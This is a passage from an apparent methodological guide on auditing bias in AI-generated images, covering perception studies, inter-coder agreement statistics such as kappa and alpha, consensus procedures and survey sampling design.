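Cleanliness has had less attention in this kind of research than race, and the closest evidence is about streets. In *Seeing Disorder*, Sampson and Raudenbush (2004) studied why some people in Chicago saw their neighborhoods as disorderly. According to their 2005 summary, *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder*, interviewers in 1995 asked 3,585 residents of 478 small areas whether litter, graffiti, vacant housing, public drinking, fighting and drug dealing were a big problem, somewhat of a problem or no problem. Meanwhile, observers drove slowly down every street with video cameras running and recorded what was there, following fixed rules.

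The residents' answers depended partly on who they were. Black residents, Latino residents and those of other groups perceived less disorder than White residents of the same small area. Women perceived more disorder than men, and older people perceived less than younger people. Sampson and Raudenbush suggest that people judge disorder against what they are used to. White residents of a segregated city would on average have seen less disorder, so they would notice a problem sooner.

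Residents also perceived more disorder where more of their neighbors were Black, Latino or poor, even at the same level of recorded disorder. The disorder on the videos alone accounted for 73% of the variation between areas in perceived disorder. But once the researchers added each area's racial and economic makeup, the link between perceived disorder and filmed physical disorder, such as litter and graffiti, disappeared, and the link with filmed social disorder fell by half.

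This result calls for some caution because poverty, segregation and litter often occur together, so their effects can be hard to separate in a regression. The cameras also ran only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., so residents might have known about problems that the observers missed. To test whether such inside knowledge explained the result, the researchers examined how 725 community leaders who worked in these areas but lived elsewhere perceived disorder. The leaders also perceived more disorder where more residents were Black, even after the researchers controlled for the recorded disorder and the residents' own reports. This makes inside knowledge a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

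These two influences call for different remedies. If groups of viewers have different thresholds for noticing dirt, an auditor can survey all of them, measure the gap, and weight the groups to match the target population. But residents of every group, including Black residents, reported more disorder as the Black share of an area rose. Surveying a more diverse set of people doesn't correct for a stereotype that every group shares. To detect one, an auditor can adapt the editing test used for age by changing only the figure's apparent race and leaving the stain on the shirt as it is.

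*Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (Quintana, Gu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States. Participants looked at pairs from a set of 400 street photographs and chose which street looked safer, livelier, wealthier, more beautiful, more boring, more depressing, greener, or better for walking, cycling or living nearby.

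Differences between the countries were noticeable but small. Within countries, the researchers found eight significant differences between demographic groups, most often between men and women and most often about safety, but none in Chile or Singapore. Personality mattered about as much as demographics, with seven significant differences, most of them between people who scored high and low on extraversion or conscientiousness.

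Familiarity had a clearer effect, though its direction varied. Participants in Santiago rated the other cities 0.48 standard deviations more beautiful than their own. Those in the Amsterdam area mostly preferred Amsterdam but found it slightly more boring than the other cities. The Nigerian participants found Abuja less beautiful and less boring. Because locals weren't consistently more favorable or more critical, an auditor can't correct for familiarity with one fixed adjustment.

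Neither study is direct evidence about cleanliness in generated images. The Chicago residents were judging places they knew, and "litter is a big problem here" is a complaint as well as an observation. Quintana and colleagues used photographs of real streets and did not ask about cleanliness. The closest traits they asked about were probably "wealthy" and "beautiful", but a poor street can be spotless. Kwon and colleagues' warning that people from different cultures may read cleanliness differently is a reasonable inference. The two studies support it, but they don't show how large the differences would be for a generated image of a man in ripped jeans.

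### How much group membership explains

Research on offensive text gives strong reasons not to treat each coder as a representative of a group, even if people in different groups see different things. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. They trained a model to predict each person's judgments, then added components for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

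The real groups helped no more than the random ones. For women, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. No difference was significant for any trait. The title refers to the well-known error of assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for each member. For example, White annotators may be quicker on average to call African American English toxic without this being true of every White annotator.

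In this test, the model had been trained on many judgments by each person, so it may already have learned everything that gender or age could have added. To address this, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also predicted the judgments of people who were not in the training data. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. For people in the training data, including their age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat, and identifying each person individually improved them far more. For new people, demographics brought almost no improvement over the text alone.

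The researchers then found that the earlier improvement was mostly for people whose combination of traits nobody else in the data shared. The model was using the demographic description to identify individuals.

Other researchers do find group differences, especially when the subject concerns the groups themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that gender, race, age and politics influence judgments in socially charged tasks but not consistently in others, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looked at comments that split annotators into opposing camps over toxicity or hate speech. The annotators' ethnicity helped explain the split in all but one of the datasets tested.

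For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of nearly equal size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. The raters judged how harmful they found 1,000 generated images together with their prompts, and how harmful they thought others would find them. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group assigns a higher harm score than one from the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

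| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but mainly because the study had almost 32,000 responses. Agreement among all raters was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had picked images that divided trained raters. The gap between agreement within a group and agreement with outsiders was sometimes larger when raters shared several traits. Young Black raters agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with outsiders, while the ratio for Black raters of all ages was 1.12.

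These numbers can be reconciled with the text studies. If the harm scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a probability of 0.57 corresponds to a gap $d$ between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, of

$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.57)\approx 0.25,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With two groups of equal size, group membership then explains a share $d^2/(d^2+4)$ of the variation in scores, or about 1.5%. So Black and White raters can differ reliably on average even though a rater's race says almost nothing about that rater's next answer.

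Groups of people whose ratings differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular pictures. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed four collections of ratings of harmful language, accounting for some people being stricter than others. In the two collections they analyzed in full, no demographic trait had a reliable effect by itself, but some traits mattered for certain texts. Older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones did. In a third collection, women tended to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. The effect of age also depended on politics, with older people giving lower ratings than younger people among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals.

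Some of these patterns may not replicate. When Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 annotators of the third collection into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Another apparent effect, involving Hindu annotators, arose because they happened to receive more of the comments with slang and misspellings, which they tended to rate as not hateful. An auditor who gives different images to different groups can easily mistake a difference between the images for a difference between the groups.

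For images, this suggests that "Do Koreans see more dirt than Americans?" is too broad a question, because the two groups might agree on mud and disagree on ripped jeans. A bias that varies with the picture in this way distorts comparisons between prompts. Experts and the public seem to differ in a similar way. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), expert raters and a demographically diverse pool disagreed often about generated images that reflected social biases, and less about sexual and violent images. The diverse raters flagged images reflecting social biases that the experts passed as safe.

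How much these differences matter to an audit depends on the number of coders. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a figure's cleanliness from 1 to 5. Ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point, and the group averages differ by a quarter of a point. A team drawn from only one group will then be off by 0.125 points from the average of the whole population. With four coders, the team's random error is 0.5 points, four times the error from drawing on one group. The two errors are equal at 64 coders. With a thousand respondents, random error falls to about 0.03 points, and the makeup of the sample becomes the main source of error.

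If the picture shows ripped jeans and the groups differ by one point, the shared error is 0.5 points, as large as the random error of a team of four.

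## Running a multiple-coder review

A careful review by several coders can reduce individual coders' errors and show readers how often the coders disagreed, but it cannot remove an error they all share. The coders have to work alone before they discuss their codes, and the auditor has to measure agreement before anyone changes a code.

### Choosing and training the coders

Each picture needs at least two coders, because nothing in a single coder's labels shows which ones are mistakes. With three, the auditor can also see which coder disagrees with the others. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) examined 251 qualitative papers from two human-computer interaction conferences. Of the 121 papers that said how many people had analyzed the data, 65 had two and 25 had only one. Only 32 of the 251 reported a measure of agreement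 between coders. The KAIST paper on ugliness is therefore not unusual in omitting one, although many of the 251 papers analyzed interviews and had less need of it.

The coders should include people who did not design the audit, since a second author may well share the first one's expectations. Varied backgrounds help too. For *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), an audit of how generators depict people who are not cisgender, six annotators with fairly diverse cultural and gender backgrounds coded the pictures, though all six were based in Europe. Six people can't stand in for the groups they belong to. But a coder who knows that shops sell new jeans with holes in them can point out a bad definition before it spoils 600 codes. (An AI model can serve as an extra coder, but it brings errors of its own.)

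The coders then practice on a pilot set of pictures from the same generators. The pilot set should include plenty of borderline cases and stay out of the final sample. The coders judge the pictures independently, compare answers, and revise the codebook wherever they understood it differently. Two of McDonald and colleagues followed a similar process to decide which papers counted as qualitative. They agreed on all of the first 30 papers but disagreed on seven of the next 70, so a pilot of only the first 30 would have missed these disagreements. They discussed those seven and divided the remaining papers between them.

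The auditor should write down the required level of agreement before coding begins. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers justify a target, such as 0.7 on one of the statistics below, and perhaps register it publicly. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to accept whatever agreement the coders reach.

### Coding blind and alone

A coder who knows that a picture came from a prompt about ugliness may look harder for dirt. Someone who isn't coding the pictures should therefore give every picture a random file name, strip its metadata, crop out visible watermarks, and shuffle the pictures from all prompts and generators together.

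Coders can sometimes infer the prompt from the picture itself. The auditor can test for this by asking the coders, after they finish, to guess the prompt type for a sample of pictures. With the three prompt types of the KAIST study, random guesses would be right a third of the time. If the coders do much better than that, their expectations could still have affected the codes.

The coders work in separate files, in different random orders, and don't discuss the pictures. The different orders keep fatigue from affecting the same pictures for everyone. When all the coders have finished, the auditor saves a locked copy of their answers.

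If there are too many pictures for everyone to code them all, the coders can divide most of them and overlap on the rest. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, each of the six annotators coded a separate batch of about 150 pictures, and two of them also coded a shared batch of 100. The agreement score covers only those two, so nobody knows whether the other four applied the codebook in the same way. Rotating the pairs would be better. For example, four coders form six pairs, and if each pair shares 20 pictures, every coder overlaps with every other and codes 60 shared pictures.

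### Cohen's kappa and rare traits

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pictures to which two coders gave the same code. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If two coders each marked a random tenth of the pictures as unclean, they would still agree on about 82% of them, nearly always because neither had marked the picture. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic when two coders judge all the same pictures, corrects for this:

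$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_{c}p_{1c}\,p_{2c},$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of pictures that the first and second coder put in category $c$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse.

The table shows two hypothetical audits of 100 pictures, both with 90% raw agreement.

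| | Rare trait | Common trait |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders answer "unclean" | 5 | 45 |
| Neither coder answers "unclean" | 85 | 45 |
| Only coder A answers "unclean" | 5 | 5 |
| Only coder B answers "unclean" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first audit, each coder marks 10 pictures as unclean, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second, each coder marks 50, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The coders have 10 disagreements in each audit. That is a good result in the second, where chance alone would produce 50, but in the first it is more than half of the 18 that chance would produce.

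Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in veterinary eye exams in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners assessed the left eyes of 60 dogs before breeding and agreed on 88% of them, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed almost every eye. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that about half the eyes passed, keeping the same 53 agreements and 7 disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

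A low kappa for a rare trait can reflect real disagreement between coders, not only a quirk of the formula. In the rare-trait audit, at least one coder marked 15 pictures as unclean, but both coders marked only five of them. This may not matter much if the auditor claims only that about 10% of the figures are unclean, because each coder found 10. It matters a great deal if the auditor also reports how many of the unclean figures are old, because the coders disagree on 10 of the 15 pictures.

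Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each category separately. If both coders mark $a$ pictures, neither marks $d$, and only one of them marks $b+c$, these figures are

$$P_{\text{pos}}=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c},\qquad P_{\text{neg}}=\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}.$$

For the rare trait, the coders' agreement is 50% on "unclean" and 94% on "not unclean". For the common trait, it is 90% on both labels. Reporting agreement separately for each label shows where the coders disagree more clearly than kappa does.

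Other statistics remove the effect of rarity. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is $2p_o-1$, which gives 0.80 for both audits. Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that AC1 stayed close to raw agreement when one category dominated, while Cohen's kappa fell. In the two audits here, AC1 is 0.88 for the rare trait and 0.80 for the common one. Reporting only the 0.88 would hide that the coders couldn't agree on which figures were unclean, and rare traits are often the ones auditors care about most. Auditors can report AC1 or PABAK next to kappa, but shouldn't replace kappa with them. Ideally, they would also publish the four counts, so readers can compute all these statistics.

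Kappa also needs a confidence interval, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, points out. With 100 pictures, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73 for the rare trait and from 0.68 to 0.92 for the common one. An auditor who expects a trait to be rare should therefore have several coders judge far more than 100 pictures, or add pictures from prompts that often produce the trait and report those separately.

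Kappa is undefined when all coders give every item the same label. In one part of *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), two annotators marked every entry they checked as factual, so chance agreement was 100% and the formula divided zero by zero. The researchers took the perfect raw agreement as a sign of high quality. It may be, but two annotators who marked every entry as factual without checking would also have agreed perfectly.

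### More coders, missing codes and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa covers three or more coders, as long as every picture receives the same number of codes. For each picture, it uses the share of coder pairs who agree. If $m$ coders judge picture $i$ and $n_{ic}$ of them choose category $c$, that share is

$$P_i=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{c}n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1).$$

If three of four coders call a figure unclean, three of the six pairs agree, so $P_i$ is 0.5. The average over all pictures, $\bar P$, takes the place of raw agreement. Chance agreement comes from the share $p_c$ of all codes that fall in each category:

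$$\kappa_F=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_{c}p_c^2.$$

This would have suited the four KAIST coders. When the same few people code every picture, the auditor can also compute Cohen's kappa for each pair and average the results. The pairwise values expose a coder who disagrees with everyone else.

*ContextBias* (2026), an audit of how bias in generated images persists across contexts, used both methods. Three annotators examined 1,200 pictures in sets of ten. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.912, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.91. The researchers computed the interval by bootstrapping, which here meant resampling the data at random, with repeats, and recalculating the statistic 1,000 times. The annotators recorded how common each trait was in a set on a scale from 0 to 10. The kappas therefore measure agreement about sets, and two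 annotators can both count three unclean figures in a set while having different figures in mind.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the three. James recommends it when some coders skipped some pictures or when the categories have an order. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For two categories, *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text from documents, gives the terms as

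$$D_o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\frac{2n_{u0}n_{u1}}{m_u-1},\qquad D_e=\frac{2n_0n_1}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the total number of codes, $m_u$ is the number of coders who judged picture $u$, $n_{u0}$ and $n_{u1}$ are the codes of each kind for that picture, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the totals for all pictures. Pictures with only one code drop out. The rare-trait audit has 200 codes, of which 20 are "unclean". Each of the 10 disputed pictures adds 2 to the sum, so $D_o$ is 20/200 = 0.10. $D_e$ is (2 × 20 × 180)/(200 × 199) = 0.181, and alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

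Ordered categories also require a choice about how heavily to weight disagreements of different sizes. On the KAIST scale of clean, neutral and unclean, a disagreement between "clean" and "unclean" is more serious than one between "clean" and "neutral", but ordinary kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa, for two coders, and the versions of alpha for ordered data count larger gaps more heavily. With squared distances, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

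No agreement statistic has a natural threshold for acceptable reliability. The best-known scale, by the statisticians Landis and Koch, labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but McDonald and colleagues point out that Landis and Koch called it "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff asks for 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through ICA* (2020) more usefully bases the required level of agreement on the purpose of the study. An auditor comparing 75% with 30% can tolerate more disagreement between coders than one comparing 12% with 8%.

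The auditor should also report coder agreement separately for each trait, because an average can hide low agreement on a difficult trait, such as hygiene, when agreement on an easy one, such as gender, is high. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, alpha averaged 0.8 but ranged from 0.56 for whether a picture contained a flag to 1.00 for whether it contained a person.

### A case: the occupations audit

In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked five generators for pictures of CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. For each occupation, one prompt was neutral, such as "A CEO in an office", and a second also asked for diversity. They collected ten pictures for each combination of generator and prompt, about 500 in total. Four annotators coded the pictures, and the researchers report a kappa of 0.82 for gender, 0.74 for race and 0.88 for whether the picture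 matched a stereotype.

The audit reports more about its coding than the KAIST paper does. But its main text and appendix describe the coding differently, although both give the same three scores.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' fields | Computer science, media and journalism | Computer science, sociology and media studies |
| Coders per picture | At least two reviewed each picture | All four labeled the dataset |
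| Statistic | "κ", type not given | Fleiss' kappa |
| Gender codes | Female, male | Female, male, ambiguous |
| Race codes | Asian, Black, White (rarer labels left out of the totals) | White, Black, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino, other or unknown |

Some of these differences may be harmless, since the annotators could have used the detailed race codes first and the researchers could have merged them later. But a reader can't tell which set of codes the 0.74 refers to, and the two could give quite different results. Suppose two coders disagree on 20 of 100 pictures, and eight of these disagreements are between East Asian and South Asian. Merging those two codes raises raw agreement from 80% to 88%. Leaving out figures who look Latino or Middle Eastern would probably raise it further, since other audits have found such figures hard to classify. The number of coders also matters.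 If two people coded some pictures and four coded others, the standard form of Fleiss' kappa would not apply, and the researchers would have needed Krippendorff's alpha.

The exclusions also affected the results. For one generator's teachers under the diversity prompt, the published shares are 43% Asian, 43% Black and 14% White. These percentages are possible with seven pictures (three, three and one) but not with the full ten. The other three presumably received one of the rarer labels, so the prompt may have produced more variety in that group than the published shares show.

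The high score for stereotype match adds little evidence. Coders marked a picture as a match if it showed, for example, a male CEO or a female nurse, so the match depends mostly on the gender code. An auditor could instead compute it from the occupation and the gender code. Coders who mark it by hand have to know the occupation, which makes it harder to hide the prompt from them. Raza and colleagues do not mention hiding anything from coders. The file names in their published code contain both the occupation and the prompt type, so a coder who saw a file name could have known whether the prompt had asked for diversity.

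The agreement score of 0.74 for race is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. This uncertainty hardly matters for the largest effects in the audit. Google's Imagen 4.0 generated only White CEOs under the neutral prompt, and 89% Asian and 11% Black CEOs under the diversity prompt. A few disputed faces can't account for such a change. The uncertainty matters more for DALL·E 3's nurses, who went from 100% Asian to 80% Asian and 20% White, because that change involves at most two pictures.

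### Perfect agreement and different answers

Raza and colleagues say their agreement scores confirm a reliable foundation for the audit, but even a kappa of 1 would not show that the codes are valid.

Suppose 20 of 100 figures have dirt on their skin or clothes, another 20 have no dirt but wear ripped jeans, and the other 60 have neither. One pair of coders counts ripped jeans as unclean, and both mark the same 40 figures. A second pair counts only dirt, and both mark the same 20. Each pair has a kappa of 1, but the first would report that 40% of the figures are unclean and the second 20%. The disagreement appears only when coders from different pairs are compared. They agree on 80 figures, with a kappa of 0.55.

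The two pairs define "unclean" differently, either in their codebooks or in their unwritten assumptions, so neither has made a coding mistake. Agreement between coders does not show which definition fits the audit's claim, so the auditor still needs separate evidence of validity, such as a survey of the target population.

In *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* (2024), Sean Halpin distinguishes internal reliability, which holds only within the team that wrote the codebook, from external reliability, which holds for other teams too. He warns that using statistics only to show internal reliability risks creating an "illusion of rigor". An auditor can test external reliability with a small sample by sending the codebook and 100 of the pictures to a second team that has never spoken to the first. If one team codes 40% of the pictures as having a trait and the other codes 20%, the written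 definitions are not enough to produce consistent coding. If the results match, the codebook works for at least one other team. Two teams from similar universities might still share the same assumptions, just as people within each of two regions can agree closely while the regions differ.

Auditors should also publish the share of pictures that each coder assigned to each category, because kappa is a poor measure of differences in strictness. In the comparison between the pairs, all 20 disagreements go in the same direction, and Cohen's kappa is 0.55. If the disagreements were split evenly, so that each coder marked 30 pictures, kappa would be slightly lower, at 0.52. Yet switching coders can double the audit's total in the first case and would not change it in the second.

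### Discussing, revising and recoding

Once the auditor has computed agreement, the coders can discuss the pictures they disagreed on. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a good way to organize this discussion. Annotators first labeled speech samples independently, and the researchers worked out the majority answer for each. Each annotator then individually reviewed the majority answers and flagged any that seemed wrong. The group then met, and the person who had flagged a sample explained why before the others responded.

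The annotators could also end with "no consensus", meaning that they still disagreed, or "cannot say", meaning that they all agreed the sample did not contain enough information. An audit of images needs the same distinction, because four coders agreeing that a blurred face can't be classified is different from two seeing a Latino man and two seeing a White man.

Discussion can make codes worse as well as better. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, gives two examples from his own projects. In one, a senior researcher and a medical illustrator together coded interviews with cancer patients. The illustrator often deferred, so the codes tended to follow the researcher's reading. In the other, members of a mixed team settled disputes by giving way on one passage in return for support on another, and they rarely recorded these trades. One researcher's recollections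 don't show how common these problems are, but both could plausibly arise in a laboratory where a professor and two doctoral students code the same pictures.

In the rare-trait audit, both coders marked the same five pictures and disagreed on ten others. Depending on how they resolve those disagreements, the final share of unclean figures could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If coder A is senior and wins every argument, the share will stay at 10%, but it will no longer reflect coder B's judgment.

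Halpin suggests that the team compare codes without names attached, rotate who leads the meeting, ask one member to argue against the emerging view, and return to hard cases after a break. Halpin also recommends keeping a log of each dispute, the reasons given and the outcome, which an outsider can check for signs that one person always wins. For a small audit, anonymous comparison and a log are probably enough.

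Majority voting settles disagreements without discussion, but it can erase a minority view. Suppose three coders judge 100 pictures, and in each picture exactly one of them, not always the same one, sees an unclean figure. By majority vote, 0% of the pictures show an unclean figure, while the average of the coders' individual rates is 33%. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, argues that majority votes silence minority perspectives and that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels. The second claim goes too far, because a clearer definition can also raise agreement without removing anyone. But an auditor who responds to a low kappa by replacing the coder who disagrees does risk silencing a minority view.

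Alternatively, auditors can keep coders' disagreement in the data. *A Friendly Face* (2023) averaged its three authors' codes for the gender, skin color and age of generated faces. If two of them coded a figure's skin as darker (+1) and one as in-between (0), the picture received 0.67. Averages work well for shares and ordered scales. They make less sense for ethnicity, where the midpoint between two codes may not describe a recognizable appearance. For ethnicity, the auditor can report the share of coders who chose each code.

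The discussion should produce better rules as well as settle cases. If the coders disagree about ripped jeans, they write a rule for them and recode every picture with damaged clothing, including those they agreed on, because two coders can easily have made the same mistake under the old rule. To test the new rule, the auditor has to measure agreement on new pictures, since the coders will remember what they decided about the old ones. If kappa is still low after two or three rounds, the trait itself may be ambiguous, and the auditor should report that instead of training the coders until they conform.

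Finally, the auditor publishes the codes assigned before discussion. Agreement after discussion is nearly perfect by design, so it doesn't show how hard the judgments were. A useful file has one table with a row for each coder and picture, giving the picture's random name, an anonymous coder number, the original code and the round of coding. A second table gives the final codes and the reasons for any changes. Readers can then recompute the results with any coder left out and see whether the main finding depends on one coder.

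### When agreement is the wrong test

Many interpretive researchers reject the idea that agreement between coders makes an analysis good. When they study interviews or pictures, they regard their own perspective as part of the method. Halpin argues that the usual case for multiple coders treats this perspective as an error to correct. He takes from the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, known for reflexive thematic analysis, the view that depth and transparency make an analysis valid. On this view, two coders who agree may have dropped whatever only one of them could see.

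These researchers rely on reflexivity instead of agreement. They examine how their background, assumptions and position affect what they notice, and record this in memos or a journal as they work. They often publish the most relevant part as a positionality statement, a short account of who they are in relation to their subject.

In an audit, such a statement is more useful the more closely it is tied to the codes. A list of the coders' genders and nationalities is of little help to someone reading a table about hygiene. It helps much more to know that all the coders grew up in cities, that they argued about work clothes, and that one of them thought the others were mistaking a farmer's clothes for neglect. Readers then know which results to doubt, but they can't correct them because they can't tell how much the coders' upbringing affected the percentages. Raza and colleagues write that their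 annotators' diversity of gender and ethnicity helped to reduce bias. That may be true, but to show it they would have to compare the different annotators' codes.

McDonald and colleagues accept much of the interpretive objection. They advise against agreement statistics when codes are only a step toward broader themes, when a single researcher has spent years in a community, or when the research aims to challenge dominant categories. In the last case, they say, requiring agreement can do harm by pushing marginal perspectives aside. But they see a strong argument for an agreement statistic whenever the findings depend on counts, and they consider the statistic more important the more interpretation a code requires.

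Their suggestion that a yes-or-no code probably needs only one coder does not suit audits of images. Their example is whether a paper mentions a certain method. "Is this person unclean?" is harder to judge, even though it also has a yes-or-no answer.

The psychologists Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe published guidelines on intercoder reliability in 2020, and Halpin cites them on both sides of the dispute. He counts them among those who question whether agreement statistics belong in qualitative research, but he also cites them for the usual case for several coders, which is that they limit individual bias and have to consider more than one reading. He also cites their advice that coders should justify their choices before they settle on a code. This advice narrows the dispute, because a coder who has to explain why a man looks unclean, and hears that a colleague saw only a mechanic, is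 being reflexive in the way interpretive researchers want.

Which position is right depends on the claim. "Only 14 of the 208 figures are people of color" is a count, which implies that other coders following the same rules would get roughly the same number. The auditor has to show that they do, and reflection can't replace that test. A claim about what the public in a particular country would see still needs a survey.

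A critic might instead make an interpretive claim, for example that the generators depict arrogance through wealth and dishonesty through business dress, and that both draw on an old idea of the villain as a rich man. Readers can judge this by looking at the pictures, weighing the argument and asking what the critic has overlooked. A good positionality statement might help them a lot, but kappa would add almost nothing. An audit can include both counts and interpretive claims as long as the auditor keeps them separate. If the critic writes that "most" dishonest figures wear suits, that is a count, and a second coder should check it.

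## Designing a survey across populations

Only a survey can show how a whole population perceives sensitive traits. How much it can correct for coder subjectivity depends more on whom the auditor asks and how than on the number of answers.

### Whose judgment matters

Suppose an audit finds that a generator draws Nigerian street vendors as dirty. If the worry is that the generator's users will get a false idea of Nigeria, the auditor should survey users, wherever they live. If the worry is that the pictures insult the people they show, Nigerian street vendors are the best judges. If the auditor wants to write that "Americans" or "Nigerians" see these figures as dirty, the auditor needs to sample the adult public in both countries.

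In-region respondents live in the region that a picture is meant to show, and out-of-region respondents live elsewhere. In-region respondents are more likely to know, for example, what vendors there normally wear, while out-of-region respondents can tell the auditor how the pictures come across abroad. If the two groups disagree, the auditor should report both answers, because the average may not reflect either group's view.

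Each of these populations is hard to survey for a different reason. Only the companies that run image generators have lists of their users, so an outside auditor has to screen a general sample. If one adult in five has used an image generator in the past month, finding 500 users means screening about 2,500 people. The people depicted are easy to identify when the prompt is "a street vendor in Lagos" but not when it is "Draw an arrogant person." A national public can contain groups that see different things, like the Chilean students, only some of whom took skin color as a sign of status.

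The auditor should name the population before recruiting anyone, because until then nobody can say whether a sample is biased.

### Where respondents come from

Crowd surveys usually rely on opt-in samples. *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help detect bad data*, by the survey company SSRS, defines these as samples that anyone with internet access can volunteer to join. Crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk are opt-in, as are most of the pools that survey vendors sell. For a probability sample, researchers draw people or addresses at random from the whole population, so nobody can volunteer.

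| Source | How people join | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd platform | They sign up for paid tasks and pick the ones they want | People who spend little time online, and most residents of countries where the platform has few workers |
| Vendor pool | A company fills quotas, such as age and sex, from panels, websites and apps | People who never join panels or click on survey invitations, even if the quotas look right |
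| Probability sample | Researchers draw people or addresses at random and invite them | People who refuse, people without a fixed address, and small groups that a random draw rarely reaches |

Samples from crowd platforms can be heavily skewed. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk to judge skin tone, and 84.2% of the 153 who finished were White. The researchers added 12 people through social channels and personal networks, which lowered the White share to 78.2%, but the final sample still had only about 11 Black respondents. An auditor could give those 11 more weight, but that would also magnify any idiosyncrasies in their answers.

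Vendors differ a lot too. For *Assessing the accuracy of online nonprobability surveys* (2016), Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to nine opt-in samples from eight vendors and compared some of the weighted results with high-quality government figures. The best sample was off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the second best by 7.2. If an auditor buys American respondents from one vendor and Nigerian respondents from another, a five-point gap between them could easily come from the vendors. It is safer to use the same kind of source, with the same quotas, in every country.

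*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared nine sources with 13,053 respondents in total and found that the more representative sources tended to score lower on response validity, which includes attention, effort and honesty. Phone use is one plausible reason. Phones are a particular problem in picture surveys because a stain that is obvious on a laptop may be invisible on a small screen. The auditor should record each respondent's device and show every picture at a fixed minimum size.

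A low price per respondent can mislead for the same reason. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* divided the total cost by the number of respondents who gave high-quality answers. The cost per high-quality respondent was $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 through Qualtrics. SONA, a free pool, took the longest to fill.

For most audits, an opt-in sample with quotas is probably good enough to test whether two groups see a picture very differently. But a claim such as "40% of Americans see this figure as unclean" needs a probability sample, or at least a small one to check the opt-in results against.

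### Wording the question

The auditor can ask about cleanliness in at least three ways:

- **Own view:** "How clean does this person look to you?"
- **Neighbors' view:** "How clean would most people in your town say this person looks?"
- **Defined criterion:** "Can you see mud, soot, grease or food on this person's skin or clothes?"

A woman in Lagos might rate a man in ripped jeans 4 out of 5, guess that her neighbors would give him 2, and answer "no" to the third question. These answers don't contradict each other, but it would make no sense to average any of them with other people's answers to a different question.

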